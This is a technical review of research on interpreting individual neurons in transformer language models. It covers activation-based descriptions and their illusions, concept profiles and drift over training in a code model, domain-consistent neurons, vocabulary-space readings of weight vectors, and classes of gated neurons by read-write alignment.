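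Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) called this problem an interpretability illusion. They studied BERT, an early transformer from Google, and collected the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in each of several datasets. The sentences from one dataset often seemed to share a simple theme, but those from another suggested a different theme for the same neuron. They attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal vectors and partly to ordinary datasets covering only a small part of the range of possible sentences. They recommended testing every hypothesis on more than one dataset. Choi and colleagues combined chat conversations with web pages to reveal more kinds of behaviour, but the problem remains because the combined data still covers only part of that range.

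Huang and colleagues tested whether neuron descriptions were accurate on text written for the purpose. They took 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each one in a sentence. If the neuron did not activate on such a phrase, this counted as a false positive for the description. To find false negatives, the team searched a large corpus for phrases that activated the neuron and checked whether they fit the description.

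The neurons fired on 64 percent of the phrases that fit their descriptions, and only 50 percent of the phrases they fired on fit the descriptions. The neuron described as responding to "days of the week" did not fire on "Thursday" in one sentence but fired in another about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The descriptions were still informative. Their F1 score, which combines the two percentages, averaged 0.56, compared with 0.00 when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons.

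Huang and colleagues use an example to show how a description can score so well and still be wrong. In it, a neuron fires only on "2000", but its description reads "the years 2000 and 2001". The original scoring used ten excerpts, five with the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones contains it is about 0.5 percent. The description would therefore almost always receive a perfect score, although half of what it predicts is false.

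Their own test is severe because it counts a neuron as active whenever its activation is above zero, so even a very weak response to an unrelated phrase counts as an error. Some of those responses may hardly affect the model. But descriptions drawn from the top five of 60,000 excerpts leave out any moderate responses that do matter. Choi and colleagues sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on activations below the top range. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on texts with no biblical content. Elhage and colleagues' toy models contained neurons that responded strongly to one feature and weakly to several others, which would produce this pattern.

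Huang and colleagues also tested for causal effects. In a typical setup, the model completes "The year after 2023 is", and the researchers replace the activation of a supposed year neuron with the value it takes when the input contains a different year. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to match. They found no evidence that the neurons causally carried the concepts in their descriptions. A neuron with a correct description can still fail this test, because other neurons may carry the same information. A classifier given the activations of 16 random neurons from a layer predicted whether a concept was present almost as well as one given 16 neurons with suitable descriptions (0.69 against 0.73).

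### Calibrated concept profiles

If a neuron's apparent meaning depends on the text, researchers need to specify the text and measure how much the result changes with it. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) does this for OpenCoder-1.5B, a code model with 147,456 gated neurons. The method starts from a concept, as sparse probing does, but trains no classifier. The concepts are 188 Python constructs, such as the for loop and the built-in function len.

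Wilam begins by declaring a distribution of prompts. A program generates short pieces of Python and draws everything around the construct (variable names, nesting, length, neighbouring statements) at the rates found in 253,398 public Python files. It keeps a log of every choice. Nobody selects prompts because they produce an interesting activation. The program generates three sets:

| Set | Contents for the for loop | Use |
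|---|---|---|
| A | Code with a for loop | Measures the response to the construct |
| B | The word "for" in comments, strings, names and other grammatical roles | Removes the response to the word itself |
| C | Ordinary code with no chosen construct | Gives each neuron's usual level and spread |

In sets A and B, Wilam reads each neuron at the construct's first token, in this case "for". Raw activations are hard to compare across neurons, because one may vary by tenths and another by tens. The method therefore converts each activation x to

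z = (x − μ₀) / σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the neuron's mean and spread on set C. It calculates them separately for 20 kinds of position, defined by the type of token and how far through the prompt it stands. The neuron's score is its average z on set A minus its average z on set B. If a neuron has a spread of 0.2 and averages 0.9 on for loops and 0.5 on the word "for" elsewhere, at the same kind of position, its score is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.2 = 2. It responds to the loop by two of its ordinary spreads more than to the word alone. The scores of all the neurons form the construct's profile, and the 5 percent with the highest scores, or 7,373 neurons, are its carriers.

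Next, Wilam generates sets A and B a second time, with the same basic code structures but different surroundings, to see how much the result varies by chance. The carriers found with the two versions of the prompts overlap by about 84 percent, compared with 28 percent in a model with random weights and 5 percent expected for two random sets of 7,373 neurons. The overlap would probably be lower with entirely new examples, because the two versions share their basic structures.

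Nine checks follow, and two must succeed before Wilam uses any profile. One shuffles the labels of sets A and B, and the other compares two halves of the same set, so neither should produce a real profile. On the 31 constructs with the necessary data, the true profile was typically 10.7 times as large as the 95th percentile of the shuffled results and 12.8 times as large as that of the split-half results. The signal is therefore far too strong to come from the calculation alone.

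The other checks show the limits of the measurement. Changing the mixture of surrounding code moved the typical profile 2.3 times as far as generating new prompts from the same mixture did. The neurons that seem to respond to a construct therefore depend partly on the code around it, which is an example of the interpretability illusion. Between 13 and 27 percent of the carriers also changed when Wilam used fewer than 20 kinds of position as the baseline.

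The profiles also show that carriers are hard to name simply. The for loop and the for of a list comprehension use the same word, but their carriers overlap by only about 25 percent. Python's for loop also begins with a different token when it is indented, and the carriers for the two tokens overlap by 49 percent. Neither the word alone nor its grammatical role alone therefore determines which neurons are carriers. A neuron can also be a carrier for many constructs. With 169 usable constructs and 5 percent of neurons in each set, the average neuron appears in more than eight sets. Wilam therefore presents the carrier set as a measurement and does not claim that each neuron in it stands for a concept.

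### Whether the same neurons carry a construct over training

In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) applied the profiles to 35 versions of OpenCoder saved during training, from 4.19 billion to 2.03 trillion tokens. In neuroscience, representational drift is a change in which neurons carry some information while the animal's behaviour stays the same. Wilam expected the set of neurons that carries each construct to stop changing at some point in training.

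The model's performance settled early on 16 constructs where the grammar fixes a later token, such as the colon after "for x in y". Its error on those tokens stopped improving by 84 billion tokens, 4 percent of the way through training. The current carriers, however, kept becoming more important. At 4.19 billion tokens, setting them to zero raised the loss by 0.06 nats more than zeroing a random set of the same size. The difference grew to 0.25 nats at 84 billion tokens and 0.40 at the end of training. An extra loss of 0.40 nats cuts the probability of the correct token by about a third.

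The set of neurons carrying a construct never stabilized for any of the 169 constructs. Only 14 percent of the neurons that carried a typical construct after 84 billion training tokens still carried it at the end of training, compared with the 84 percent overlap between twin batteries. Removing the old set from the finished model raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing a random set, but the uncertainty range included zero. The finished model thus depended on its current carriers and had largely stopped depending on the old ones.

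The change slowed during training. After accounting for measurement noise, a carrier set lost 40 percent of its neurons over 20,000 to 30,000 training steps soon after 84 billion tokens, and 30 percent over the same interval late in training. Many of the lost neurons came back. Of 18 million departures from a carrier set, 57 percent ended in a return, compared with 17 percent for similar neurons that were outside the set at the same moment. Wilam describes a lasting pool of neurons able to carry a construct, with the current set as a changing sample of that pool.

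In 92.5 percent of departures, the neuron's score fell by more than the difference between the twin batteries, and stricter cut-offs gave the same result. This is fairly good evidence that the changes were not just neurons slipping from slightly above the 5 percent cut-off to below it. Wilam corrected the rule for detecting a settled set after seeing the data, but had a fairly good reason. The original rule, which had dated 12 constructs as settled, compared each saved version with later ones. Near the end of training, only the nearest later version was available, so the carrier sets looked more alike. When Wilam added artificial settling to the data, the corrected rule detected an abrupt stop more than 99 percent of the time. It could not detect a gradual stop that began at a trillion tokens or later, so slow settling near the end of training remains possible.

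The cause is still uncertain. Wilam favours the idea that many sets of neurons can do the same job, and that random variation in training moves the model among them. This would explain why performance stays steady and old carriers return, but a single training run is not enough to distinguish it from other explanations. Carrier changes slowed for every construct on a branch of training with a falling learning rate, but the training data changed at the same moment, so either could be responsible.

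Results from other models are mixed. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026), which Wilam cites, found that the 1 percent of neurons most important for a set of facts in OLMo-7B overlapped by at most 10.2 percent between versions tens of thousands of training steps apart. But Yao and colleagues (2026) found that the number of neurons that make verbs agree with their subjects in Pythia fell from 555 to a few dozen during training, and that these then largely persisted. Small groups of neurons chosen for their effect on one task may be more stable than sets of thousands chosen for how they respond.

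Drift matters for naming neurons mainly when someone reuses labels after further training, which may leave a list made for an earlier version badly out of date. A released model has fixed weights, so its neurons do not drift while people use it. Wilam's test tracks which neurons belong to each construct's set and does not measure whether every neuron keeps its full detect signature.

### Steady contributions within a domain

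Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, look for neurons in a finished model that contribute steadily across inputs from a given domain, such as programming. They call this property functional consistency. It describes the neurons' output and does not identify the words or features that make them fire.

At each token, RACE adds up the writes of all the neurons in a feed-forward block and finds the direction of the total, d, scaled to length 1. For neuron j with activation aⱼ and write vector cⱼ, its contribution is

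eⱼ = aⱼ (cⱼ · d)

Suppose the block adds (3, 4) to the residual stream, so that d = (0.6, 0.8), and one neuron's share of this is (1, 2). The neuron's contribution along d is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, out of a total of 5. A negative value would mean that the neuron reduced the block's output along d.

RACE measures these contributions at every token the model generates on a set of problems. It then ranks neurons by a cautious estimate of their average contribution, which is lower when there are few tokens or the contributions vary widely. A neuron that contributes 1 on each of four tokens ranks above one that contributes 4 once and 0 three times, although both average 1. This correction accounts for uncertainty about the average, so it shrinks as the number of tokens grows. With thousands of tokens, a neuron with occasional large contributions can rank almost as high as a steady one with the same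 average.

Wang and colleagues tested the ranking by setting the five highest-ranked feed-forward neurons in each layer of Qwen3-4B to zero. They had chosen these neurons using MBPP+, a set of Python problems. Accuracy on HumanEval+, another set of Python problems, fell from 84 percent to zero, while accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell only from 94 to 93 percent. But accuracy on MBPP+ itself fell only from 82 to 74 percent, so the removal may have disrupted something particular to HumanEval+, such as the expected form of the answer, more than the ability to program. Zeroing the neurons with the highest average contribution also reduced HumanEval+ accuracy to zero, so the ranking's correction for uncertainty added little here.

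Larger removals had clearer effects. When the team removed 1 percent of the feed-forward neurons in each layer, excluding any that also ranked highly on Wikipedia text, accuracy fell to 3 percent or less on both programming benchmarks and from 94 to 85 percent on the mathematics benchmark. It did not fall on a test of general knowledge. In OLMo-3.1-32B, removing 1 percent of neurons chosen for mathematics lowered the score on one mathematics benchmark from 86 to 57 percent and on another from 80 to 14 percent.

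RACE also worked on a narrow behavior, writing Python comprehensions, which are a compact way to build lists and similar objects. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 Python statements containing comprehensions to choose ten neurons per layer. Removing these neurons from Qwen3-4B reduced the number of its MBPP+ answers with comprehensions from 55 to 16. The neurons clearly matter for this behavior, but some could fire on almost any code, and others could support a later step in writing a comprehension. RACE identifies neurons that are useful in a domain, but they need separate tests before anyone can give them a detect signature.

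### How many neurons have a stable detect signature

Under a loose test, almost every neuron has what looks like a detect signature. Geva and colleagues' students found at least one recurring pattern, and usually several, for every neuron they examined. Choi and colleagues' average of 0.61 also suggests that short descriptions capture much of the strongest activity of typical neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, as judged by a simulator trained for the task.

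The proportion is much smaller for close matches. In GPT-2 XL, only about 0.6 percent of neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and even those descriptions failed on many of Huang and colleagues' test phrases. The share of neurons with a describable signature could be higher than 0.6 percent, because better explainers find descriptions that GPT-4 missed. But a high score can't establish that a neuron has such a signature without further tests on varied text.

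Retraining is another strict test, and it doesn't rely on anyone's description of a neuron. *Universal neurons in GPT2 language models* (2024) compared activations on 100 million tokens across GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting point, and found that only 1 to 5 percent of neurons had a counterpart in the other models that consistently fired on the same inputs. Nandan and colleagues (2025), whose work Wilam discusses, found that more than 80 percent of such universal neurons in GPT-2 small persisted between 100,000 and 300,000 training steps. These neurons are the best candidates for stable labels, although a neuron can recur in every model and still respond to several unrelated things.

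As a rough estimate, therefore, the descriptions of most neurons hold under loose tests, and those of a few percent or less hold under strict ones. The two figures come from different models and measure different kinds of stability. None of these studies counts the neurons whose descriptions hold across datasets, at all levels of activation and over further training.

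## What a neuron's weights say it reads and writes

The descriptions in the previous section depended on which texts the researchers ran through the model. A neuron's read and write vectors are the same for every text, so a name based on them could avoid this problem. But a weight vector is only a list of numbers, so interpreting it requires choosing something to compare it with. The obvious choice is the output vocabulary matrix, which the logit lens also uses.

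### Write vectors as word lists

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, multiplied write vectors from every layer of two models by this matrix. This gives each neuron a fixed score for every token. When the neuron fires, it multiplies each token's probability by exp(activation × score), and the softmax then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Before rescaling, an activation of 2 multiplies the probability of a token with a score of 0.5 by about 2.7 and divides that of a token with a score of −0.5 by the same factor. The order of the tokens is the same for every positive activation, so anyone can find the highest-scoring tokens without running the model.

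The team took ten random neurons from each layer of GPT-2 small and of WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, 280 in all. Graduate students looked at each neuron's 30 highest-scoring tokens and noted any pattern that at least four of the tokens shared. One list from GPT-2 included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi", and another included "which", "whose" and "whom".

The students matched 55.1 percent of the tokens to a pattern in WikiLM and 37 percent in GPT-2. For random vectors with the same mean and spread, they matched 22.7 and 16 percent. These are shares of tokens, not shares of interpretable neurons. A neuron with a single four-token pattern would have only 13 percent of its tokens matched. All the patterns in WikiLM's random vectors were names, which make up much of that model's vocabulary, so the gap is wider for other kinds of pattern. The true share may also be higher,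 because the students needed 8.5 minutes per neuron, saw the tokens without context, and would have missed patterns that require special knowledge, such as villages in Europe near rivers.

The students matched far fewer tokens when the researchers projected the output of a whole feed-forward block. Excluding punctuation and very common words, they matched 19.7 percent of tokens in WikiLM and 11.8 percent in GPT-2. This supports reading the neurons one at a time. However, some neurons in the upper layers promote rare tokens that the model is unlikely to choose. Geva and colleagues suggest that these neurons pass the existing prediction along without changing its leading candidates. If so, even a readable list of their top tokens is a poor guide to what they do.

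### Splitting a weight vector into cleaner parts

A neuron with several jobs may produce a list with several themes, or one with no visible theme at all. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, look for simpler vectors inside such a neuron's weights. They use kurtosis, a statistic that tends to be high for neurons that promote one concept:

kurtosis = average of ((z − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

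Here z is a token's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores over the vocabulary. The fourth power gives a few extreme scores much more weight than many moderate ones. Subtracting 3 makes the result zero for a normal distribution, and an untrained neuron's scores are roughly normal.

In a vocabulary of ten tokens, suppose one write vector gives "tea" a score of 3 and the other nine tokens −1/3 each, while another gives five tokens a score of 1 and five a score of −1. Both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the excess kurtosis is 5.1 for the first and −2 for the second. Kurtosis doesn't measure whether the extreme tokens have anything in common, so in a full-sized vocabulary, a vector that promoted only "tea", "Ohio" and "seven" would also have high kurtosis.

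Avrahamy and colleagues tested the link with single concepts on neurons from Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that Hong and colleagues had identified as promoting one concept each. The median neuron in this set had higher kurtosis than 90 percent of random neurons from the same layers in Llama, and 95 percent in OLMo. Some association was likely because these neurons were already known for their clear vocabulary projections. In OLMo 2 7B, kurtosis began near zero, rose early in training, and became highest in the middle and final layers.

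The method, called ROTATE, splits one weight vector w as follows:

1. Reflect w to obtain a new vector v of the same length, using a reflection that the algorithm can adjust.
2. Adjust the reflection to raise the kurtosis of v's token scores, with a penalty for moving v away from the direction of w.
3. Save v as a "vocabulary channel", hide the tokens with its most extreme scores, and start again from w.

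The researchers repeat this 50 times for each vector. Hiding tokens is essential because otherwise the search keeps finding nearly the same channel. In one comparison, 20 channels accounted for 78 percent of the vector's length with hiding and 19 percent without it. The search also kept choosing "glitch tokens", which appeared so rarely in training that their vectors have extreme lengths, so the researchers had to exclude them. Four runs from different random starts found similar channels, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9.

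ROTATE found separate channels for "until" and "negative" in the read vector of one neuron in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. On real text, the neuron's activation is negative on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817" and positive on code with comparison operators and on formal discussions of plus and minus. The two channels match these two uses, which a single label would probably not distinguish.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 neurons in each of four layers. A language model first described each channel from its 50 top tokens and some texts that activated it, so the descriptions depend on text even though the channels do not. In the sentence test, a language model wrote 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 that didn't, and a channel passed if the neuron fired significantly more strongly on the fitting ones. In the matching test, a judge model was given a text that strongly activated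 the neuron and had to pick the description of the best-aligned channel from five options. For comparison, the team described the SAE latents that aligned best with each neuron. The table gives percentages, and its SAE results are from the better of two versions.

| Model and layer | Sentence test: ROTATE | Sentence test: SAE | Sentence test: random | Matching test: ROTATE | Matching test: SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
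| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 71 | 49 | 25 | 55 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 58 | 46 | 20 | 49 | 41 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 46 | 34 | 17 | 55 | 42 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 47 | 37 | 24 | 60 | 49 |

ROTATE beat the 20 percent that guessing would give on the matching test, so it clearly finds something about the neurons, though about half of its channels in Gemma failed the sentence test. The comparison with SAEs is less telling, because these SAEs were trained on the residual stream and not designed to split up neurons. The researchers also chose layers that suit the vocabulary matrix. In the other layers they tried, 43 to 50 percent of channels passed the sentence test, and the matching score fell as low as 36 percent.

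In a further check on 20 neurons in Gemma, 97.1 percent of the channels' top tokens were outside the original vector's 200 highest-scoring tokens. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues conclude that ROTATE finds tokens that the ordinary projection misses. But a median rank near the middle also means that the original vector hardly favours most of these tokens, so only tests on the running model can show that the channels belong to the neuron.

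The team therefore removed single channels from the weights. Removing a channel from a read vector brought the neuron's activation close to zero on the texts assigned to that channel and left it almost unchanged on other texts. The drop is partly a product of the method, since each text was assigned to the channel that aligned with it most strongly. The near-absence of change on other texts is better evidence that the channels are separate. For write vectors, the researchers inserted the vector into a prompt that gets the model to describe the vector's content. Removing a channel cut the frequency of its top tokens by 87 to 90 percent. Removing a different channel from the same neuron raised their frequency by 14 to 24 percent on average, but the effect varied greatly between cases.

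Combining the channel descriptions also gave good descriptions of whole neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, a judge model compared these ROTATE descriptions with those by Choi and colleagues, which rely on the texts with the highest activations. The ROTATE descriptions won 63 to 69 percent of the comparisons on texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation. On the highest-ranked texts, they had almost no advantage over descriptions that combined top examples with ordinary vocabulary lists. The weights seem to help most in describing moderate activations, which top examples leave out.

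### Naming writes from predictions

A write vector shows which tokens a neuron would promote if it fired, but the tokens it helps predict also depend on when it fires. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin finds that the vector and when the neuron fires matter about equally. The write vector alone narrows the tokens only to about a seventh of the vocabulary. Oskin therefore names a component's write from the predictions it contributes to, which requires running the model on text again.

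Oskin trained the model, which has the GPT-2 small architecture. It has 46,080 components: 36,864 feed-forward neurons and 9,216 attention channels. An attention channel is one coordinate of an attention head's output. Like a neuron, it adds a varying multiple of a fixed write vector to the residual stream.

For each of 1.5 million predictions, Oskin uses direct logit attribution to find the components that contributed most to the predicted token, and adds the token to each component's list. A component is covered if it is among the strongest contributors to at least one prediction, and characterized if it is among them for at least 20. Its list is coherent if the tokens are more alike than random tokens of similar frequency, judged by how words are used in the training text. A component counts as named if it is characterized and its list is coherent.

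| Contributors taken from each prediction | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 | Enough for 90% of the net contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 42.6% | 53.4% | 64.9% | 85.9% |
| Characterized | 32.1% | 43.0% | 54.3% | 57.2% |
| Coherent, among those characterized | 91.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% | 84.3% |
| Named | 29.5% | 38.9% | 47.7% | 48.2% |

Under the most generous setting, 48.2 percent of the components, or about 22,200, get a name. This figure includes attention channels as well as neurons. The share for neurons alone is probably similar, since Oskin found that about a third of each kind was characterized when both had the same number of places among the top contributors.

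Most of the names describe grammatical categories. One component promotes negated auxiliaries such as "don't", and others promote first names, units of measurement or words that open a sentence. Only 0.1 percent of components write a single token, but in about a third, one token accounts for at least half of the component's total contribution. Many lists therefore consist of one main token and some minor ones.

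Oskin then deleted components to see whether their attributed contributions matched the effects of removing them. The correlation was r = 0.60, so attribution explains about 36 percent of the variation in the effect of deletion. Deleting a component credited with less than 5 percent of the push towards a token lowered the token's logit by about a third. The drop was about 0.8 logits for components credited with 5 to 15 percent, and more than 2 logits for those credited with more than 15 percent. A component's share of the push towards a given token is fairly steady from text to text, typically varying by about a quarter of its average.

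The named components are mostly late in the model. Only 1 or 2 percent of the neurons in the first layers are characterized, compared with a quarter by layer 6, half by layer 8 and 95 percent in the last layer. When an early neuron has no name, it is usually because it doesn't appear among the top contributors often enough. Incoherent lists are rarely the reason, since coherence stays between 80 and 99 percent at every depth. The lists are also broader in the last layer, where nine tokens make up half of a typical component's contribution, compared with two in the middle layers.

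Part of this depth pattern comes from the method, which counts only what a component writes directly to the output. Oskin found that the later half of the model received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. But removing the top 16 components from the later half changed 32 percent of predictions, and removing the top 16 from the earlier half changed 29 percent. About a quarter of all components contribute to predictions without ever ranking among the strongest. Many of these supply inputs to components that do, a function that can't be named using this method.

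A gated neuron's name must also account for the sign of its activation. In Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, nearly half of the components that carried a prediction had negative activations, so they promoted the tokens at the bottom of their write vector's list. Oskin amplified components and tested whether their listed tokens gained more than the tokens listed for other components. When the lists didn't account for sign, the components with negative activations passed this test in 4 percent of cases in Llama and 11 percent in Qwen. With the correct sign, about 96 percent of all the edits passed.

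### Reading what drives a neuron

A neuron's read vector can also be compared with the vocabulary matrix, but in Oskin's test this identified few of the tokens that drive the neuron most strongly. To find those tokens, he placed each of the 512 most frequent tokens in turn at the same position in 16 texts, averaged the neuron's activation over the texts, and took the eight tokens with the highest averages. The vocabulary matrix recovered only 7 percent of them, or about half a token per neuron, while random guessing would recover 1.6 percent.

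This happens because inner layers often use different coordinates from the output, which also limits the logit lens. Suppose the row for "tea" is (1, 0), but by layer 6 the positions that hold "tea" have an average state of (0, 1). A layer 6 neuron with the read vector (0, 1) responds strongly to "tea", although the dot product of its read vector with the row is zero.

Oskin's remedy is a separate token table for each layer. For layer l and token t, the entry is the average input to the feed-forward block when t stands at the chosen position:

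E(l, t) = average over texts of the input to layer l with token t in place

The score of a token is then the dot product of the read vector with E(l, t), minus the average over all the candidate tokens. Subtracting the average removes any effect the layer has on every token alike. Unlike the tuned lens, the table requires no training, but building it requires running the model on text. Oskin built the table and measured the drivers on different texts, so that the two could not agree merely because of chance features of the same contexts.

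With the layer's own table, agreement rose from 7 to 58.9 percent, or nearly five of the eight drivers. That is close to the best possible result, because measuring the drivers on two separate sets of texts gives only 72.4 percent agreement. (Both figures are corrected for chance.) Agreement falls by about 18 points if one defines the drivers by ranking the tokens within each text and averaging the ranks, instead of averaging the activations.

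Agreement also falls as the list gets longer. For the top 256 of the 512 tokens, it is −9.5 percent after correction for chance. This means the list from the weights contains about 45 percent of the true top half, compared with 50 percent for a random list.

The cause is the shape of GELU, the model's activation function, which rises with its input only above about −0.75. Below that, a larger dot product gives a lower activation. For example, an input of −1 gives about −0.16, while −3 gives about −0.004. Around 60 percent of the model's dot products fall in this reversed range. The strongest drivers usually have positive dot products, so ranking by dot product orders them correctly, but a list of 256 tokens extends far into the reversed range.

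Two checks support this explanation. Oskin took the recorded dot products and applied other functions to them before averaging. With sigmoid or softplus, which always rise, the order of the dot products matched the order of the activations at 96 to 99 percent for every list length. With GELU, the match was 67 percent for eight tokens and 55 percent for 32. The other check uses attention channels, which read their input without an activation function. Their agreement rose from 84 to 90 percent as the list grew from 8 to 128 tokens out of 256, while that of neurons fell from 60 to −12 percent. (Models that Oskin trained with functions that always rise also avoid the decline.)

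The reversal is a less serious problem for naming than one would expect from the negative score. In the reversed range, all activations are between about −0.17 and 0, so the tokens there have similar effects on the neuron. A short list of the tokens that activate the neuron most strongly can be right even if the remaining tokens are in the wrong order.

### What the word lists leave out

The read-side test covers only 512 frequent tokens, about 1 percent of GPT-2's vocabulary. For a neuron that responds to a rare surname, the test would still list eight common tokens, and that list might be correct for the 512 tokens tested. The test also changes one token at a time, so it can miss neurons that respond to a phrase or to the topic of a passage.

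Many neurons in ordinary models show little preference for particular tokens. Oskin compared each neuron's response with those of random directions in the same layer, and counted the neuron as selective if its response was more concentrated on a few tokens than those of 95 percent of the random directions. About 5 percent of neurons would pass by chance, and 38 percent passed in Oskin's own model. In twelve models trained by others, the share ranged from 11 percent in OPT 125M to 40 percent in Llama 3.2 1B, with 22 percent in GPT-2. The 58.9 percent agreement comes from Oskin's own small model, so it may not hold in models with fewer selective neurons.

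In the middle layers, the vocabulary matrix is often also the wrong basis for interpreting what a neuron writes. Oskin found that the residual stream rotates from layer to layer and takes on the form of output tokens only near the end. When he used the vocabulary matrix to describe what one component passed to another, the description didn't correlate with what the receiving component read (−0.02). Describing both in terms of the receiving layer's own table raised the correlation to 0.28. ROTATE has the same limitation, because it searches only for directions that stand out in the vocabulary. Avrahamy and colleagues note that it can't describe neurons that regulate the model's confidence or process word positions.

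A correct list of tokens can also be hard to name. Of the 40 tokens that most strongly drove a typical neuron, only 11 had vectors similar to one another in the model's token matrix. Those 11 accounted for 28 percent of the neuron's response to the 40. Many of the others belong to grammatical classes, such as auxiliaries or words that open a clause. Members of a class can fill the same place in a sentence, but their vectors need not be similar, and no single token names the class.

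Oskin made some of these lists more readable by sorting the tokens by which earlier layers supplied most of the neuron's response to them. This split one mixed list into groups that included capitalised sentence openers and third-person pronouns. The method for tracing these sources is still weak in ordinary models. For tokens without an obvious group, it ranked a true driver above another candidate 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

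Finally, a neuron may respond to a token only because it passes information about that token from one layer to the next. This could be common, since in Oskin's model a fixed linear map of the incoming state accounted for 74 percent of what a typical layer added to the residual stream, whatever token the model was about to predict. A neuron that mostly passes along information about "tea" would look the same in these tests as one that uses "tea" to help choose the next word. Oskin therefore treats the share of a neuron's response that forms a recognisable concept as an upper limit on how much of what the neuron does concerns meaning.

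## How what a neuron detects relates to what it promotes

A neuron that responds to "tea" may add more of the "tea" direction to the residual stream, remove some of it, or add a different direction. The cosine between the neuron's read and write vectors helps distinguish these cases. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

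Take a ReLU neuron with the read vector w = (1, 0) and a stream x = (2, 1), so that its activation is 2. The table shows what happens with three different write vectors, each of length 1:

| Effect on what it read | Write vector | Cosine | Stream afterwards | New reading along w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthens it | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (3.6, 2.2) | 3.6 |
| Removes it | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 | (0.4, 2.2) | 0.4 |
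| Leaves it and writes something different | (0, 1) | 0 | (2, 3) | 2 |

All three versions fire on the same inputs, so a description based on activating texts would be the same for each. The first two also add 1.2 to the second entry of the stream. So even with a cosine of 0.8 or −0.8, a good part of what a neuron writes lies outside the direction it reads.

In a real model, unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles. The cosine between two random directions in a stream of width 4,096 typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.5 is very unlikely to occur by chance.

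### Suppression and entropy neurons

Researchers studying older, ungated models first noticed neurons whose output opposes their input. For example, the "weather" neuron in OPT-66b lowers the score of the word it detects. Gerstner and Schütze describe such neurons in OPT's early layers as token detectors that suppress repetition.

*Universal neurons in GPT2 language models* (2024) classified neurons mainly by their write vectors. A prediction neuron raises the scores of a small set of tokens, and a suppression neuron lowers the scores of such a set. A partition neuron raises the scores of one large set and lowers those of another. Suppression neurons seemed to fire when a token from their set was plausible but not certain, a condition that can't be inferred from a list of the tokens they suppress.

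Entropy neurons, which Stolfo and colleagues (2024) studied in more detail, promote no particular tokens. They write in directions that the output vocabulary matrix maps almost to zero, so their vocabulary projections would look meaningless, but they affect the prediction through the final rescaling. Suppose a stream has two entries, where the first is the difference between two tokens' logits and the second does not directly affect either logit. If the stream is (3, 0) and the model rescales it to length 3, the favoured token has a probability of 95 percent. An entropy neuron that adds (0, 4) makes the stream (3, 4), which rescales to (1.8, 2.4), and the probability falls to 86 percent. The neuron has made the model less confident without changing the tokens' ranking.

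When Gerstner and Schütze adapted these roles to OLMo-7B, only 0.8 percent of its 352,256 neurons fit any of them, although this share depends on the cut-offs they chose. Only two neurons counted as entropy neurons. The 2024 study of GPT-2 also calculated the cosines between read and write vectors, which ranged from roughly −0.8 to 0.8, but did not interpret them.

### Six classes of gated neurons

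Gerstner and Schütze took up this comparison for gated neurons. They studied twelve models with about 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Yi families. In a gated neuron, which adds silu(g · x) (u · x) c to the stream, the write vector c can line up with the gate vector g, with the other read vector u, with both or with neither. This gives six classes:

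| Cosine of u and c | c lines up with g | c does not line up with g |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Below −0.5 | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| In between | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

Here c counts as aligned with g if their cosine is above 0.5 or below −0.5. The sign doesn't matter, because reversing both u and c flips it without changing what the neuron does.

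Suppose a neuron's u and c both point towards "review", and its g points towards "the next word is a verb". This conditional enrichment neuron strengthens whatever evidence the stream contains about "review", for or against, when the model predicts a verb. If c pointed the opposite way, it would be a conditional depletion neuron and would weaken that evidence. A proportional change neuron could have g and c pointing towards "review" and u towards "verb". When "review" is present, it adds more of "review" if the model predicts a verb and subtracts some if it doesn't.

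In Llama 3.2 3B, a quarter of all neurons write in a direction that they also read, and the share rises to about half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80 percent of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. In OLMo-7B, conditional enrichment makes up 35 percent of all neurons, proportional change 7 percent and conditional depletion 4 percent. Unconditional enrichment and depletion together make up 0.3 percent, and orthogonal output neurons make up 55 percent.

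The pattern across depth is similar in all twelve models. Conditional enrichment dominates the early-middle layers, and the median cosine of u and c is positive there. The median turns negative towards the last layers, where depletion neurons are more common. Some models also have many conditional depletion neurons in the middle and later layers.

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early neurons add related information about whatever the text mentions. For example, a neuron in layer 4 of OLMo-7B fires on "Ireland", and all three of its vectors have "Ireland" among their top tokens when compared with the model's input vocabulary. Late depletion neurons may remove information that the next prediction doesn't need. Gerstner and Schütze had not yet tested either idea by ablation.

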